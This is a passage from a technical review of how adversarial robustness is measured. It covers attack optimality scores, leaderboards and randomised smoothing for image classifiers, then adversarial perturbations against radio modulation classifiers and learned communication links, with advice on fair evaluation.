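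Here c is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and the curves plot robust accuracy against budget from 0 to ε₀. The score is 1 if the attack matched the smallest known change for every image and 0 if it found no successful change within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Clean accuracy is 100% and ε₀ is 4. The area under the best attack's curve is the mean of the four values, 2.5. A weaker attack finds changes of 2, 2 and 4 for the first three images and fails on the fourth, which counts as 4 because the calculation stops at ε₀. Its area is 3, so its optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.67. At a budget of 2, both attacks leave robust accuracy at 50%, so a test at that budget would not show the difference between them. At a budget of 3, the best attack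 leaves robust accuracy at 25% and the weaker one leaves it at 50%.

Only a few attacks, including the improved gradient search from AutoAttack, came close to the best known results. No attack reached an average optimality of 100%, which supports using several attacks together. However, the score is relative to the attacks in the comparison, so if all of them miss the same weakness, an attack can score 100% and still overstate a model's robustness.

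Different implementations of the same attack could produce very different scores. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the sum of their sizes, the original code for the improved gradient search had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, had 26%. Cinà and colleagues found that ART started the search five times by default and the original only once, so ART used up its passes before it could explore smaller budgets. The low score therefore applies to that version under that limit on computation, and more passes might have improved it.

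The original code was not always better either. On ImageNet with the l2 norm, it scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used a different loss, scored 95.9%. One implementation of a different attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing attacks without such a limit, which would have revealed this fault immediately.

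In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advised practitioners to check attack code before using it to evaluate a model, and warned that certification could be invalid if the test behind it was flawed. The limit of 2,000 passes makes the comparison between attacks fair, but a security assessor has no reason to stop there if an opponent who has captured the model could keep attacking it for weeks.

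### Leaderboards and shared test tools

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences in 2022 and listed each one's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known value. Both figures are useful because the first comes from the same test for every model, while the second can include results from other attacks. Cinà and colleagues criticise the leaderboard for using a single arbitrary budget. Rankings can change with the budget, so a user who needs a different one can't rely on the published order.

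The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also tried to standardise testing through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. In 2021 the programme released Armory, a software platform for running attacks and defences under repeatable conditions. Armory can use attacks from ART. A second laboratory can repeat a test to check its result, but a faulty or badly configured attack will give the same misleading result each time. The AttackBench findings on ART are a reason to check the attack settings, as well as the defence, in any Armory test.

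### Measuring the attacker's time

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, argues that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a model will perform against attacks in the real world. One objection concerns the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million tests without an error. Meyers considers this impractical for every software change in a safety-critical system, and proposes measures based on time:

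adversarial failure rate = incorrect answers on attacked inputs ÷ attack time

time to failure = total attack time ÷ number of failures

If an attack runs for 600 seconds and causes 400 errors, the failure rate is 0.67 per second and the time to failure is 1.5 seconds. Meyers also writes the failure rate as one minus the number of correct answers per unit of time, but this is true only if the model gives exactly one answer per unit of time. The Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH) compares the resources needed to build a model with those needed to attack it successfully, so that developers can reject vulnerable designs early.

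These measures account for how long an attack takes to prepare, which robust accuracy does not. An opponent who needs an hour to alter each input is less dangerous to a system that must decide within seconds than one who needs a millisecond. However, a computer ten times as fast would cut the time to failure in the example to 0.15 seconds without any change to the model. A weak attack also causes fewer errors in the same time, so it inflates the time to failure just as it inflates robust accuracy.

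The evidence for Meyers's broader claim is limited. He used standard image collections, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, along with recorded network traffic, text messages and social media data, and he simulated the attacks on a computer. Such experiments can show that a metric fails to predict the result of another laboratory attack or leaves out cost, but they cannot show how well any metric, including his own, predicts whether real opponents would succeed against equipment in service.

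### Certification by randomised smoothing

A proof avoids the problem of weak attacks. One of the models that Croce and Hein tested, by Zhang and colleagues, came with a proof that it classified at least 93.32% of test images of handwritten digits correctly under any attack within the stated budget. The developers had measured 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. The true value therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. For most large networks, such exact proofs take too much computation.

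Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every entry. If the most common label has probability p, it cannot change for any perturbation with an l2 norm below

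R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the most common label from all others, and the perturbation pushes the cloud straight towards it. If 90% of the copies lie on the original side, the cloud's centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The most common label can change only when the centre reaches the boundary and half the copies lie on each side.

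More noise increases the radius if p stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to reduce p. The system must also estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the same label, a tester who wants 99.9% confidence can claim only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.28.

Even a radius of 0.32 can be small in practice. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about 1.5 steps out of 255. Changing every number by eight steps gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than five times the radius, so this guarantee does not cover the l∞ budget in the table above.

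The same calculation works for radio. Suppose a classifier receives 256 numbers per burst, scaled so that their average square is 1. The burst's total energy is 256, and a perturbation of length 0.32 has an energy of about 0.1, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio is about −34 dB. The guarantee covers only an attacker whose signal reaches the classifier with at most about 1/2,500 of the original signal's power.

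The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which may have to run the network thousands of times for each input. A user who runs the network once to save time loses the guarantee. The certified label can also be wrong, for example if an opponent has poisoned the training data so that the network consistently gives the wrong label. The radius does not cover larger natural changes, such as a new type of transmitter or a vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle.

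### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two defences should hold at least the following fixed:

- the test inputs, their preparation and the rule for counting inputs that the model already gets wrong
- the norm and the range of budgets
- what the attacker knows and can observe, including any filter or other defence
- the versions and settings of the standard attacks, after a check that they succeed with an unlimited budget
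- the computation allowed per input, and the hardware if the measure involves time
- the effort that testers spend on adapting attacks to each defence

Adaptive attacks will differ between defences, because an attack designed to get past a filter may be useless against a model that adds noise. Testers can still compare defences fairly by spending the same number of working days attacking each one, with the same level of access to its code. They should report these results separately from those of the standard attacks, together with clean accuracy, so that a buyer can see how much each defence depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

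## Recognising radio modulation under interference and attack

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a steady carrier wave in an agreed way, called modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, so each symbol, the basic unit of transmission, carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol, 8PSK uses eight phases to carry three, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. Schemes with more bits per symbol send data faster, but their symbols lie closer together, so it takes less noise to turn one into another.

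The intended receiver of a radio signal normally knows its modulation, but an eavesdropper has to work it out before recovering any bits. Modulation recognition, or automatic modulation classification, identifies the modulation from the received signal alone. A signals intelligence system first finds a transmission in the spectrum, then isolates it in time and frequency, classifies its modulation and tries to decode it. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a battlefield where allied forces use such a classifier to intercept sensor data that enemy units exchange by radio. The enemy adds small perturbations to its own transmissions so that the classifier names the wrong modulation.

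The attacker in this kind of test is a transmitter protecting its messages by trying to fool an eavesdropper's classifier. Armed forces can be on either side. An intelligence unit needs to know when to trust its classifier, and a communications unit may want to know how well a perturbation would hide its signals.

### What the classifier receives

A receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. The comparison gives two numbers per sample, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q. These are the coordinates of a point whose distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. In BPSK, the two symbols lie at opposite points, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Many recent classifiers take these raw I/Q samples as input, without measurements designed by an engineer.

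Much of the research uses two public datasets from the RadioML series. RML2016.10A contains 220,000 signals of 11 modulation types, generated with the GNU Radio software at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal has 128 samples, or 256 numbers, which gives the classifier only 16 symbols at eight samples per symbol. RML2018.01A contains over 2.5 million signals of 24 types, each with 1,024 samples.

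Researchers disagree about where the second dataset came from. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (Yang and Sahay, 2025) describes it as recorded over the air on a wireless testbed, but *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) refers to its "channel simulation". A buyer who requires tests on real recordings should ask how the supplier obtained the signals rather than rely on the dataset's name.

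### Three power ratios

Let Ps be the power of the signal, Pn the power of the noise and Pδ the power of the perturbation. The three ratios, in decibels, are:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Ps / Pn)

PSR = 10 log₁₀(Pδ / Ps)

PNR = 10 log₁₀(Pδ / Pn)

A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and 3 dB is about a factor of two. Since Pδ/Pn equals (Pδ/Ps) × (Ps/Pn), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

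PNR = PSR + SNR

A perturbation with a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB has 1% of the signal's power. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is −10 dB, so it has a tenth of the noise power. At an SNR of 20 dB, its PNR is 0 dB, so it has the same power as the noise. The same transmission can therefore have a different PNR at each receiver.

Zhang and colleagues follow a convention that treats a perturbation as imperceptible if its PNR is 0 dB or less. At an SNR of 20 dB, this limits the perturbation to 1% of the signal's power. At an SNR of 0 dB, it allows a perturbation as strong as the signal, and at −10 dB, one ten times as strong. An evaluation that fixes the PNR across all SNRs gives the attacker far more power relative to the signal at low SNRs than at high ones.

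Recordings already contain noise, so a recording's total power is Ps + Pn. Zhang and colleagues correct for this when they convert a PNR into an l2 budget. Yang and Sahay divide the perturbation's power by the power of the whole received signal and then add the SNR. This makes their PNR too low by 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB and 10.4 dB at −10 dB.

An l∞ budget ε can also be converted into a PSR. Suppose that the average of I² + Q² is 1 and that the attacker changes both components of every sample by +ε or −ε. The perturbation then has a power of ε² + ε² in every sample, so

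PSR = 10 log₁₀(2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 this PSR is −17 dB, and −20 dB corresponds to an ε of about 0.071. An attack that changes some values by less than ε has a lower PSR.

The formula gives the wrong result if the signal has a different scale. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, set the energy of each symbol to 1 and spread it over eight samples, so the average power per sample is 1/8. They give an ε of about 0.079 for a PSR of −10 dB. A reader who assumed unit power per sample would calculate −19 dB from that ε and think the perturbation had about an eighth of its true power relative to the signal.

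### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues distinguished three positions for an attack:

- With direct access, the attacker changes the samples just before they enter the classifier. Nothing can distort the perturbation on the way, but the attacker must already have broken into the eavesdropper's equipment.
- In self-protection, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. The perturbation passes through the same channel as the signal and also reaches the intended receiver.
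- In a cover attack, a separate device transmits the perturbation, and the two signals combine at the eavesdropper. One such device could protect several small transmitters, but its perturbation must work without precise timing.

They tested the first two and left the third for later work. In both cases the attacker knew the classifier's parameters, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates the gradient of the loss once and moves every I and Q value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The classifier was a network with two convolutional layers, which detect short patterns in the samples, and two more layers that combine the results. For most tests they trained it on RML2016.10A, then generated new signals in BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16 to attack.

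With direct access and no added noise, a PSR of −10 dB pushed accuracy below random guessing, which is about 9% for 11 types. Random noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to reduce accuracy by the same amount. A test with ordinary interference can therefore badly overstate how well a classifier will perform against a designed perturbation of equal power.

The researchers also trained three versions of the network that differed only in how many samples they received. The 512-sample version was the most accurate under the weakest attacks, but the 256-sample version was more accurate once the PSR rose above −55 dB. Above −15 dB, the 128-sample version was the most accurate and the 512-sample version the least. A buyer who compared the three only on unaltered signals would choose the 512-sample version, despite its poor accuracy under strong attack.

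Stronger perturbations didn't always work better. One QAM16 signal fooled the network at a PSR of about −30 dB, but at the highest powers the network again identified the signal as a form of QAM and chose the wrong form only by a narrow margin. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, so a rise in measured accuracy means that the attack missed perturbations within its budget that would have caused errors. FGSM takes a single step at full power, and a better search might have found more errors.

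### Bit error rate as a limit on the attacker

Flowers and colleagues used the bit error rate (BER), the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver gets wrong, to assess perturbations. A perturbation that hides the modulation is useless to a transmitter if the intended receiver can't read the message. Image researchers often limit perturbations to changes that a person would not notice, but this limit has little meaning for radio because nobody judges a message by looking at its waveform.

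Even small error rates matter because, if one bit in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, a 1,000-bit message arrives without an error only 37% of the time. The evaluator can set a maximum BER and measure how far the attacker can lower the eavesdropper's accuracy without exceeding it. The perturbation this limit permits differs between modulations, even at the same power.

| Modulation | PSR | Eavesdropper's classifier | Effect on the sender's own link |
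|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | Wrong nearly always at high SNR, right 20% of the time at 10 dB | About 2 dB more power needed for the same BER |
| BPSK | −4 dB | Right about 0% of the time | About 4 dB more power needed for the same BER |
| 8PSK | −8 dB or more | Accuracy can fall below 20% | Bit errors even without noise |
| QAM16 | −4 dB | Attack often harms the link more than the classifier | BER of about 16% even without noise |
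| QAM16 | 0 dB | Attack often harms the link more than the classifier | BER of about 25% even without noise |

BPSK tolerates the attack best because its two symbols are far apart. At SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation at a PSR of −4 dB fooled the classifier almost every time with no noticeable effect on the BER. QPSK needed about 4 dB more power, or 2.5 times as much, to keep the same BER while holding the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%. The perturbation itself also uses power, more than a quarter of the total at that PSR. Transmitting at higher power makes the signal easier to detect, which neither BER nor classification accuracy measures.

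For QAM16, the researchers suggest that a force may do better to lower its power or steer its antenna away from an eavesdropper who already receives a weak signal. They add that a sender can switch to a slower modulation. Hiding the modulation therefore means giving up transmission power or data rate, and a study that reports only how often classifiers are fooled omits that loss.

The BER limit depends on conditions that the eavesdropper can't observe, including the noise at the intended receiver. A tester who assumes that the enemy needs a very low BER will allow too little perturbation and overrate the classifier. It is safer to repeat the evaluation for several SNRs at the intended receiver and several acceptable BERs.

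### How the receiver weakens an attack

A perturbation calculated for one exact recording may fail when the eavesdropper's recording differs slightly. Flowers and colleagues tested three such differences.

The first was noise. For one BPSK signal with a PSR of −10 dB, adding a little noise, at an SNR of 17 dB, let the classifier give the right answer in some of 1,000 trials. Once the noise had about half the perturbation's power, the classifier's average output favoured the correct modulation type. Noise can therefore help the eavesdropper, although it makes unaltered signals harder to classify. It did not have this effect in the 8PSK and QAM16 examples, so a tester can't assume that noise will defeat a perturbation.

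Next, the researchers shifted the signal's frequency, which happens when the eavesdropper makes a small error in estimating the carrier frequency. An offset of only 0.1% of the sampling rate raised accuracy on the perturbed signals by about 10%. Shifting the start of the recording by four samples, or half a symbol, raised it by 20% at a PSR of −12 dB. The researchers do not say whether these figures are percentage points. They consider timing differences almost certain in practice, because an eavesdropper doesn't know exactly when a transmission begins.

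An eavesdropper could exploit this by classifying several shifted versions of each signal and checking whether the answers agree. This takes more computing power, which a small field receiver may not have. A fair test of the method needs an adaptive attack, with perturbations designed to survive the shifts.

SNR values from this study should also be compared with care. The researchers report SNR as energy per symbol divided by noise density. With eight samples per symbol, this gives values 9 dB higher than dividing signal power by the noise power in the whole sampled band.

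### Error-correcting codes

The BER figures above are for messages without error correction, but most real systems add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors. The Hamming (7,4) code sends four data bits as a block of seven and can correct any single wrong bit. If 1% of bits arrive wrong and the errors are independent, only 0.2% of blocks contain two or more errors. At the 16% BER for QAM16 in the table, 31% of blocks do. With this code, a mild perturbation does the sender almost no harm, but a link with a high BER remains unreliable.

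In *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020) trained a neural network to perturb signals so that they evade an eavesdropper's classifier but remain readable to the intended receiver. Training balanced penalties for correct classification by the eavesdropper, errors at the receiver and the perturbation's power. In simulations with QPSK and the Hamming (7,4) code, the network trained with the code needed about 1.5 to 2 dB less SNR to reach a BER of one in 1,000 than the network trained without it.

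Part of this gain comes from the code itself. When both versions sent coded messages, training with the code still improved communication by roughly 25%, though the eavesdropper's accuracy rose slightly at some SNRs. An evaluator of the eavesdropper's classifier should therefore set the attacker's limit on the BER after decoding, because a limit on the BER before decoding would rule out perturbations that a real sender could tolerate. How bit errors lead to lost blocks and messages is a separate question about the radio link.

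### Filters and the shape of the spectrum

An attack can also avoid disrupting the intended receiver by putting much of its perturbation outside the signal's band, where the receiver filters it out, but the eavesdropper can filter it out too. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, note that unusual energy outside the band may also reveal the attack. They replaced the power penalty with one that compares the frequency content of the perturbation and the original signal. This kept more of the perturbation in the band, but the version that kept the most there also produced more bit errors. They judged the spectral shape mainly from plots, so the work gives no threshold that a tester could adopt.

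Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured how a filter affects an attack's fooling rate. This is an attack success rate defined as the share of correctly classified signals whose label changes after the perturbation. They used simulated signals of 26 modulation types from the HisarMod2019.1 dataset, at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, so the PNR was −2 dB.

A filter reduced the fooling rates of four standard attacks from 92–98% to 41–45%. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack, which takes the filter into account and confines its perturbation to the signal's band. The filter gave almost no protection against this attack, which had a fooling rate of 93% without the filter and 90% with it. The rate stayed at about 88% or more with other filter types and widths.

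Wen and colleagues also proposed a narrowband PSR, which compares the power of the perturbation and the signal after they have passed through the filter. For the standard attacks, filtering lowered the PSR by only 1.3 to 1.6 dB, or roughly 25% to 31% of the perturbation's relative power, yet it halved the fooling rate. So although a power ratio can limit an attacker, it does not predict how well a perturbation will work. The paper prints the narrowband ratios without their minus signs, which matters when comparing the published values.

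### Detection and uncertainty

A classifier could reduce the harm from an attack by warning that its answer is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues added such a detector to their network and tested it on 1,000 unaltered signals and 1,000 perturbed ones, all at an SNR of 10 dB. They count a perturbed signal as a success if the system either names the right modulation or flags the attack. A system that flagged every perturbed signal without identifying any could therefore score 100% on them. The warnings would stop the eavesdropper wasting effort on decoding and might prompt it to try another method, but the enemy's message would remain hidden. An intelligence unit therefore needs separate figures for signals identified and attacks flagged.

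Yang and Sahay combined 15 networks by averaging their probabilities. They measured uncertainty in several ways, including how often the system gave one modulation type a probability above 0.8 and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct type and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. With only two types, a classifier that gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, while one that gives each type 0.5 scores 0.5.

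The combined system had better Brier scores than a single network on ordinary test signals, and it kept more of its accuracy under FGSM. But the researchers report accuracy and not the uncertainty measures for the attacks, so the results do not show that its probabilities were reliable under attack. One of their tests fixed the PNR at 5 dB for every SNR. At an SNR of −10 dB, their formula allows a perturbation about 32 times as powerful as the whole received signal, so failure there is little evidence of how the system would handle subtle attacks.

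### New signals and unfamiliar attacks together

A classifier may face new radio conditions at the same time as an attack that its developers never tested. Owfi and colleagues trained classifiers on RML2016.10A and tested them on attacked signals from RML2018.01A. They used seven modulation types that appear in both datasets, so random guessing would be wrong 85.7% of the time. They generated the perturbations with substitute networks, as a black-box attacker would.

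| Training before the change | Error rate with no adaptation | Error rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Unaltered signals | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Unaltered and attacked signals | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Many kinds of attack, in a form that prepares the network to adapt | 53.6% | 39.1% |

The adapted versions received ten labelled signals of each type from the new dataset, along with unlabelled ones. Training on unaltered signals alone left the classifier only slightly better than guessing. The best method halved the error rate but still misclassified about four signals in ten. Labelled examples may also be hard to obtain from an enemy. Owfi and colleagues expect them to come from pilot signals, known transmissions that cooperating radios use to measure a channel, but an eavesdropper can't rely on having those.

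The error rates combine the effects of new signals and attack, so we can't tell from them which raised the error more. A tester deciding whether to collect more recordings or strengthen the classifier against perturbations should test both old and new signals, each with and without an attack.

### What averages hide

Researchers often summarise a classifier with a single accuracy figure across every SNR and modulation type. On RML2016.10A, half of the SNR levels are below 0 dB, where the noise is stronger than the signal. A classifier that is right on 10% of these signals and 90% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 50%. If an attack cuts its accuracy on the stronger signals to 60% and does not affect the weaker ones, overall accuracy falls by only 15 points, although accuracy on the signals worth trying to decode falls by 30.

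The results of Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *Beyond Raw IQ*, show how much the choice of signals matters. They compressed each signal from 2,048 numbers to 16 and classified it into one of 11 types, at nine SNRs from −10 to 30 dB. Grouping their published results in different ways gives the following means:

| Signals included | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All types, all SNRs | 49% |
| All types, SNR of 0 dB or less | 36% |
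| All types, SNR of 10 dB or more | 56% |
| Three analogue types, all SNRs | 87% |
| Eight digital types, all SNRs | 35% |

The overall figure describes neither the analogue nor the digital signals well. An eavesdropper interested in enemy data links should expect 35% accuracy, and only 25% for QPSK. More signal power does not fix this, since accuracy barely improves beyond 10 dB. The test set had only 825 signals, about 75 per type if evenly divided, so small differences between types may be due to chance. The gap between analogue and digital signals is far too large for that.

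The researchers also report an F1 score for each modulation type, ranging from 25% for QPSK to 94% for one form of amplitude modulation. F1 combines the share of a type's signals that the classifier identifies with the share of its answers naming that type that are correct. A classifier that answered "QPSK" every time would identify every QPSK signal, but its F1 score for QPSK would be low because most of its answers would be wrong.

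Averaging over SNR can also hide a change in which model performs better. Swarup and Hiremath's compressed version did considerably better on the noisiest signals than a network that received the raw samples, but worse at high SNR. The right choice depends on how far the eavesdropper will be from the transmitters.

Results by modulation matter even more against an opponent, who can choose which modulation to use. If the opponent learns that the classifier is weak on QPSK, most intercepted signals may be QPSK, whatever its share of the test set. A useful report therefore gives accuracy for every combination of modulation, SNR and PSR tested, with the number of signals behind each figure. It should also show which modulations the classifier confuses. A classifier that mistakes QAM16 for QAM64 still identifies the right family, which narrows the next attempt at decoding, but one that mistakes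 QAM16 for analogue speech misleads the analyst.

### Frozen receivers and simulated channels

Adjusting a receiver after seeing the test results can make it look more robust than it is. To avoid this, Han, Cui and Li (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification*, fixed all the decision rules on separate validation data before testing. Their receiver has a main classifier, which several others can overrule when past evidence suggests that the change will help. They tested it under 11 synthetic conditions, including frequency offsets, mismatches between the I and Q channels, and fading, in which reflected copies of a signal strengthen or weaken it.

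The rules improved accuracy in all 11 conditions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was above zero in each. On the ordinary RML2016.10A test signals, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 66.3%. This is a net gain, after subtracting new errors from corrections. A gain of 2.7 points on 10,000 signals could come from 300 corrections and 30 new errors, or from 1,270 corrections and 1,000 new errors. Han and colleagues recommend counting both, so that an operator would know how often the added classifiers turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Their stress test covers natural disturbances but not attacks, and improvement in every condition does not mean that the receiver is accurate enough for any particular mission.

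None of the attack experiments described here sent a perturbed signal from one physical radio to another. The attacks that Flowers and colleagues call "over the air" passed through a channel simulated in GNU Radio, with noise and frequency offsets. DelVecchio and colleagues also simulated noise and timing offsets. Wen, Owfi and Zhang, each with colleagues, altered signals from datasets. Yang and Sahay used RML2018.01A, which may contain real recordings, but they added their perturbations afterwards by computer, so theirs was an attack with direct access.

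Real equipment could change the results in either direction. A power amplifier can distort a perturbation, and an analogue-to-digital converter may round part of it away. Real transmitters also distort ordinary signals, which may confuse a classifier without any attack. A transmission test would need a perturbing transmitter, an intended receiver and an eavesdropper, with the BER and the classifier's accuracy measured on the same transmissions. The tester should repeat the test once with the perturbation switched off and once with random noise of equal power in its place, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the equipment. The same radios could also help to test transmitter identification, which uses the effects of small hardware differences on signals to tell radios apart.

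## Radio links and networks controlled by learned components

The previous section covered modulation classifiers used by an eavesdropper. A force can also use machine learning in its own communications to encode messages, check which radio sent them or manage the network that carries them. Failures may result in a lost message, an intruder on the network or a slow connection, so each system needs a different outcome measure.

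### Learned links and block error rate

In a conventional radio link, engineers design the error-correcting code, the modulation and the decoder separately. A learned link replaces them with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together so that the one at the receiver recovers what the one at the transmitter sent. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) explains that most autoencoders compress data by removing redundancy, but those for radio channels often add it to protect messages from noise.

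Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System*, simulated a link that sends four bits at a time. The transmitter turns each of the 16 possible blocks into seven numbers, and the receiver picks the most likely block from the numbers that arrive. The usual outcome measure for such a link is the block error rate (BLER):

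BLER = blocks decoded wrongly ÷ all blocks sent

A block counts as wrong if any of its four bits is wrong. A receiver that guessed at random would have a block error rate (BLER) of 15/16, or about 94%. If a message needs 25 blocks and the errors are independent, 78% of messages arrive intact at a BLER of 1%, but only 28% do at 5%.

The researchers tested three channels. The Gaussian channel only adds random noise. In the Rayleigh channel, the signal arrives as many reflected copies, so its strength varies at random. The high-speed-railway channel also has a direct path, with about 1.9 times the power of the reflections. Without an attack, the learned link had a lower block error rate (BLER) on all three channels than a conventional link using BPSK and the Hamming (7,4) code.

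The researchers then trained a network to generate perturbations without knowing which block the transmitter is sending. They compared it with Gaussian jamming (ordinary random noise) and three earlier attacks, including one from *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019). They plotted BLER against PNR at an SNR of 8 dB. The table gives the increases they report at a PNR of 0 dB, where the perturbation has about 16% of the signal's power.

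| Attack | Gaussian channel | Rayleigh channel | Railway channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator by Chen and colleagues | +119.7% | +80.3% | +79.9% |
| Sadeghi and Larsson | +65.5% | +57.8% | +45.6% |
| Attack adapted from the Carlini–Wagner image attack | +72.7% | +47.4% | +9.2% |
| Universal perturbation from image research | +49.4% | +25.8% | +29.1% |

Gaussian jamming was the weakest attack on every channel, but the researchers show it only as a curve.

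The baseline for these percentages is unclear. A noise jammer at a PNR of 0 dB doubles the total noise, which lowers the SNR by 3 dB. If the noise power is measured along the line between the two symbols, lowering the SNR from 8 to 5 dB raises the BLER for BPSK with the Hamming code from about 0.07% to 2.7%, a factor of more than 30. An increase of 119.7% only slightly more than doubles the BLER, so the baseline is unlikely to be a link without interference. At the same SNR and PNR, Chen and colleagues also report a 22 dB change in BLER, which is a factor of about 158 if they convert BLER to decibels in the same way as power. The percentages may be increases over Gaussian jamming, but Chen and colleagues don't state this. A buyer should ask for the BLER itself without interference, under jamming, and under the designed attack.

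Training the attack's generator requires the transmitted blocks and the decoder's inputs and outputs, so an enemy would probably have to capture a radio or build a substitute. The researchers call the attack grey-box, although their abstract describes it as needing no information about its target.

### Comparison with a jammer of equal power

A communications officer already has to plan for jamming, for instance by raising power, steering antennas or changing frequency. For a learned link, the officer needs to know how much more an opponent could disrupt it with a designed attack than with ordinary jamming from the same transmitter. A hundredfold rise in block error rate (BLER) under a designed attack isn't enough to judge this, because noise of equal power might cause the same rise.

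Suppose a noise jammer needs a PSR of −4 dB at the receiver to push the BLER to 10%, and a designed perturbation needs −10 dB. The 6 dB difference means the opponent needs only a quarter of the power with the perturbation. In free space, where received power falls with the square of the distance, the same transmitter could work from twice as far away. If both needed −4 dB, the opponent would gain nothing from studying the neural network, and existing plans against jamming would still apply.

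The officer also needs the same figures for a conventional link. Sadeghi and Larsson found that designed perturbations damaged learned links more than jamming did, and that classical codes withstood both better than autoencoders. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) also reports that attacks degrade autoencoders more than conventional systems, and compares the learned system's BLER with that of BPSK with Hamming coding. The learned link in the 2025 study beat that combination when there was no attack, so a buyer who tested only in ordinary noise could choose the link that does worse under attack.

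Newer results for a more realistic system are less alarming. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) covers simulated neural receivers that use a 5G error-correcting code, with 1,392 information bits in each block of 2,784. Two attacks produced almost the same BLER curve as a Gaussian jammer of equal power. All three had no effect up to a PSR of −8 dB and made nearly every block fail at 0 dB. Another attack raised the BLER to about ten times the jammer's, but it was overfitted to the channel used to calculate it. The much longer code may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, though the systems also differ in other ways.

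A receiver can't predict random noise, but it can estimate a fixed perturbation from pilot signals and subtract it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) therefore generates a different perturbation for each transmission. Against an autoencoder trained to resist attacks, this method still raised the BLER by four orders of magnitude at a PSR of −6 dB, while a single fixed perturbation was mostly ineffective. A test without such defences may exaggerate the advantage of a fixed perturbation over a jammer.

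A conventional jammer can also do better than white noise. To join a 5G network, a phone first sends a short signal on the random access channel. *Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026) showed in over-the-air experiments that low-power jamming of this signal can keep phones off the network. A fair comparison should include such a jammer, because an opponent who can block access with so little power has little reason to attack a neural network. It should also state average and peak power at the victim's receiver, since a short burst can have the same average power as continuous noise but a much higher peak.

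### Identifying radios by their hardware

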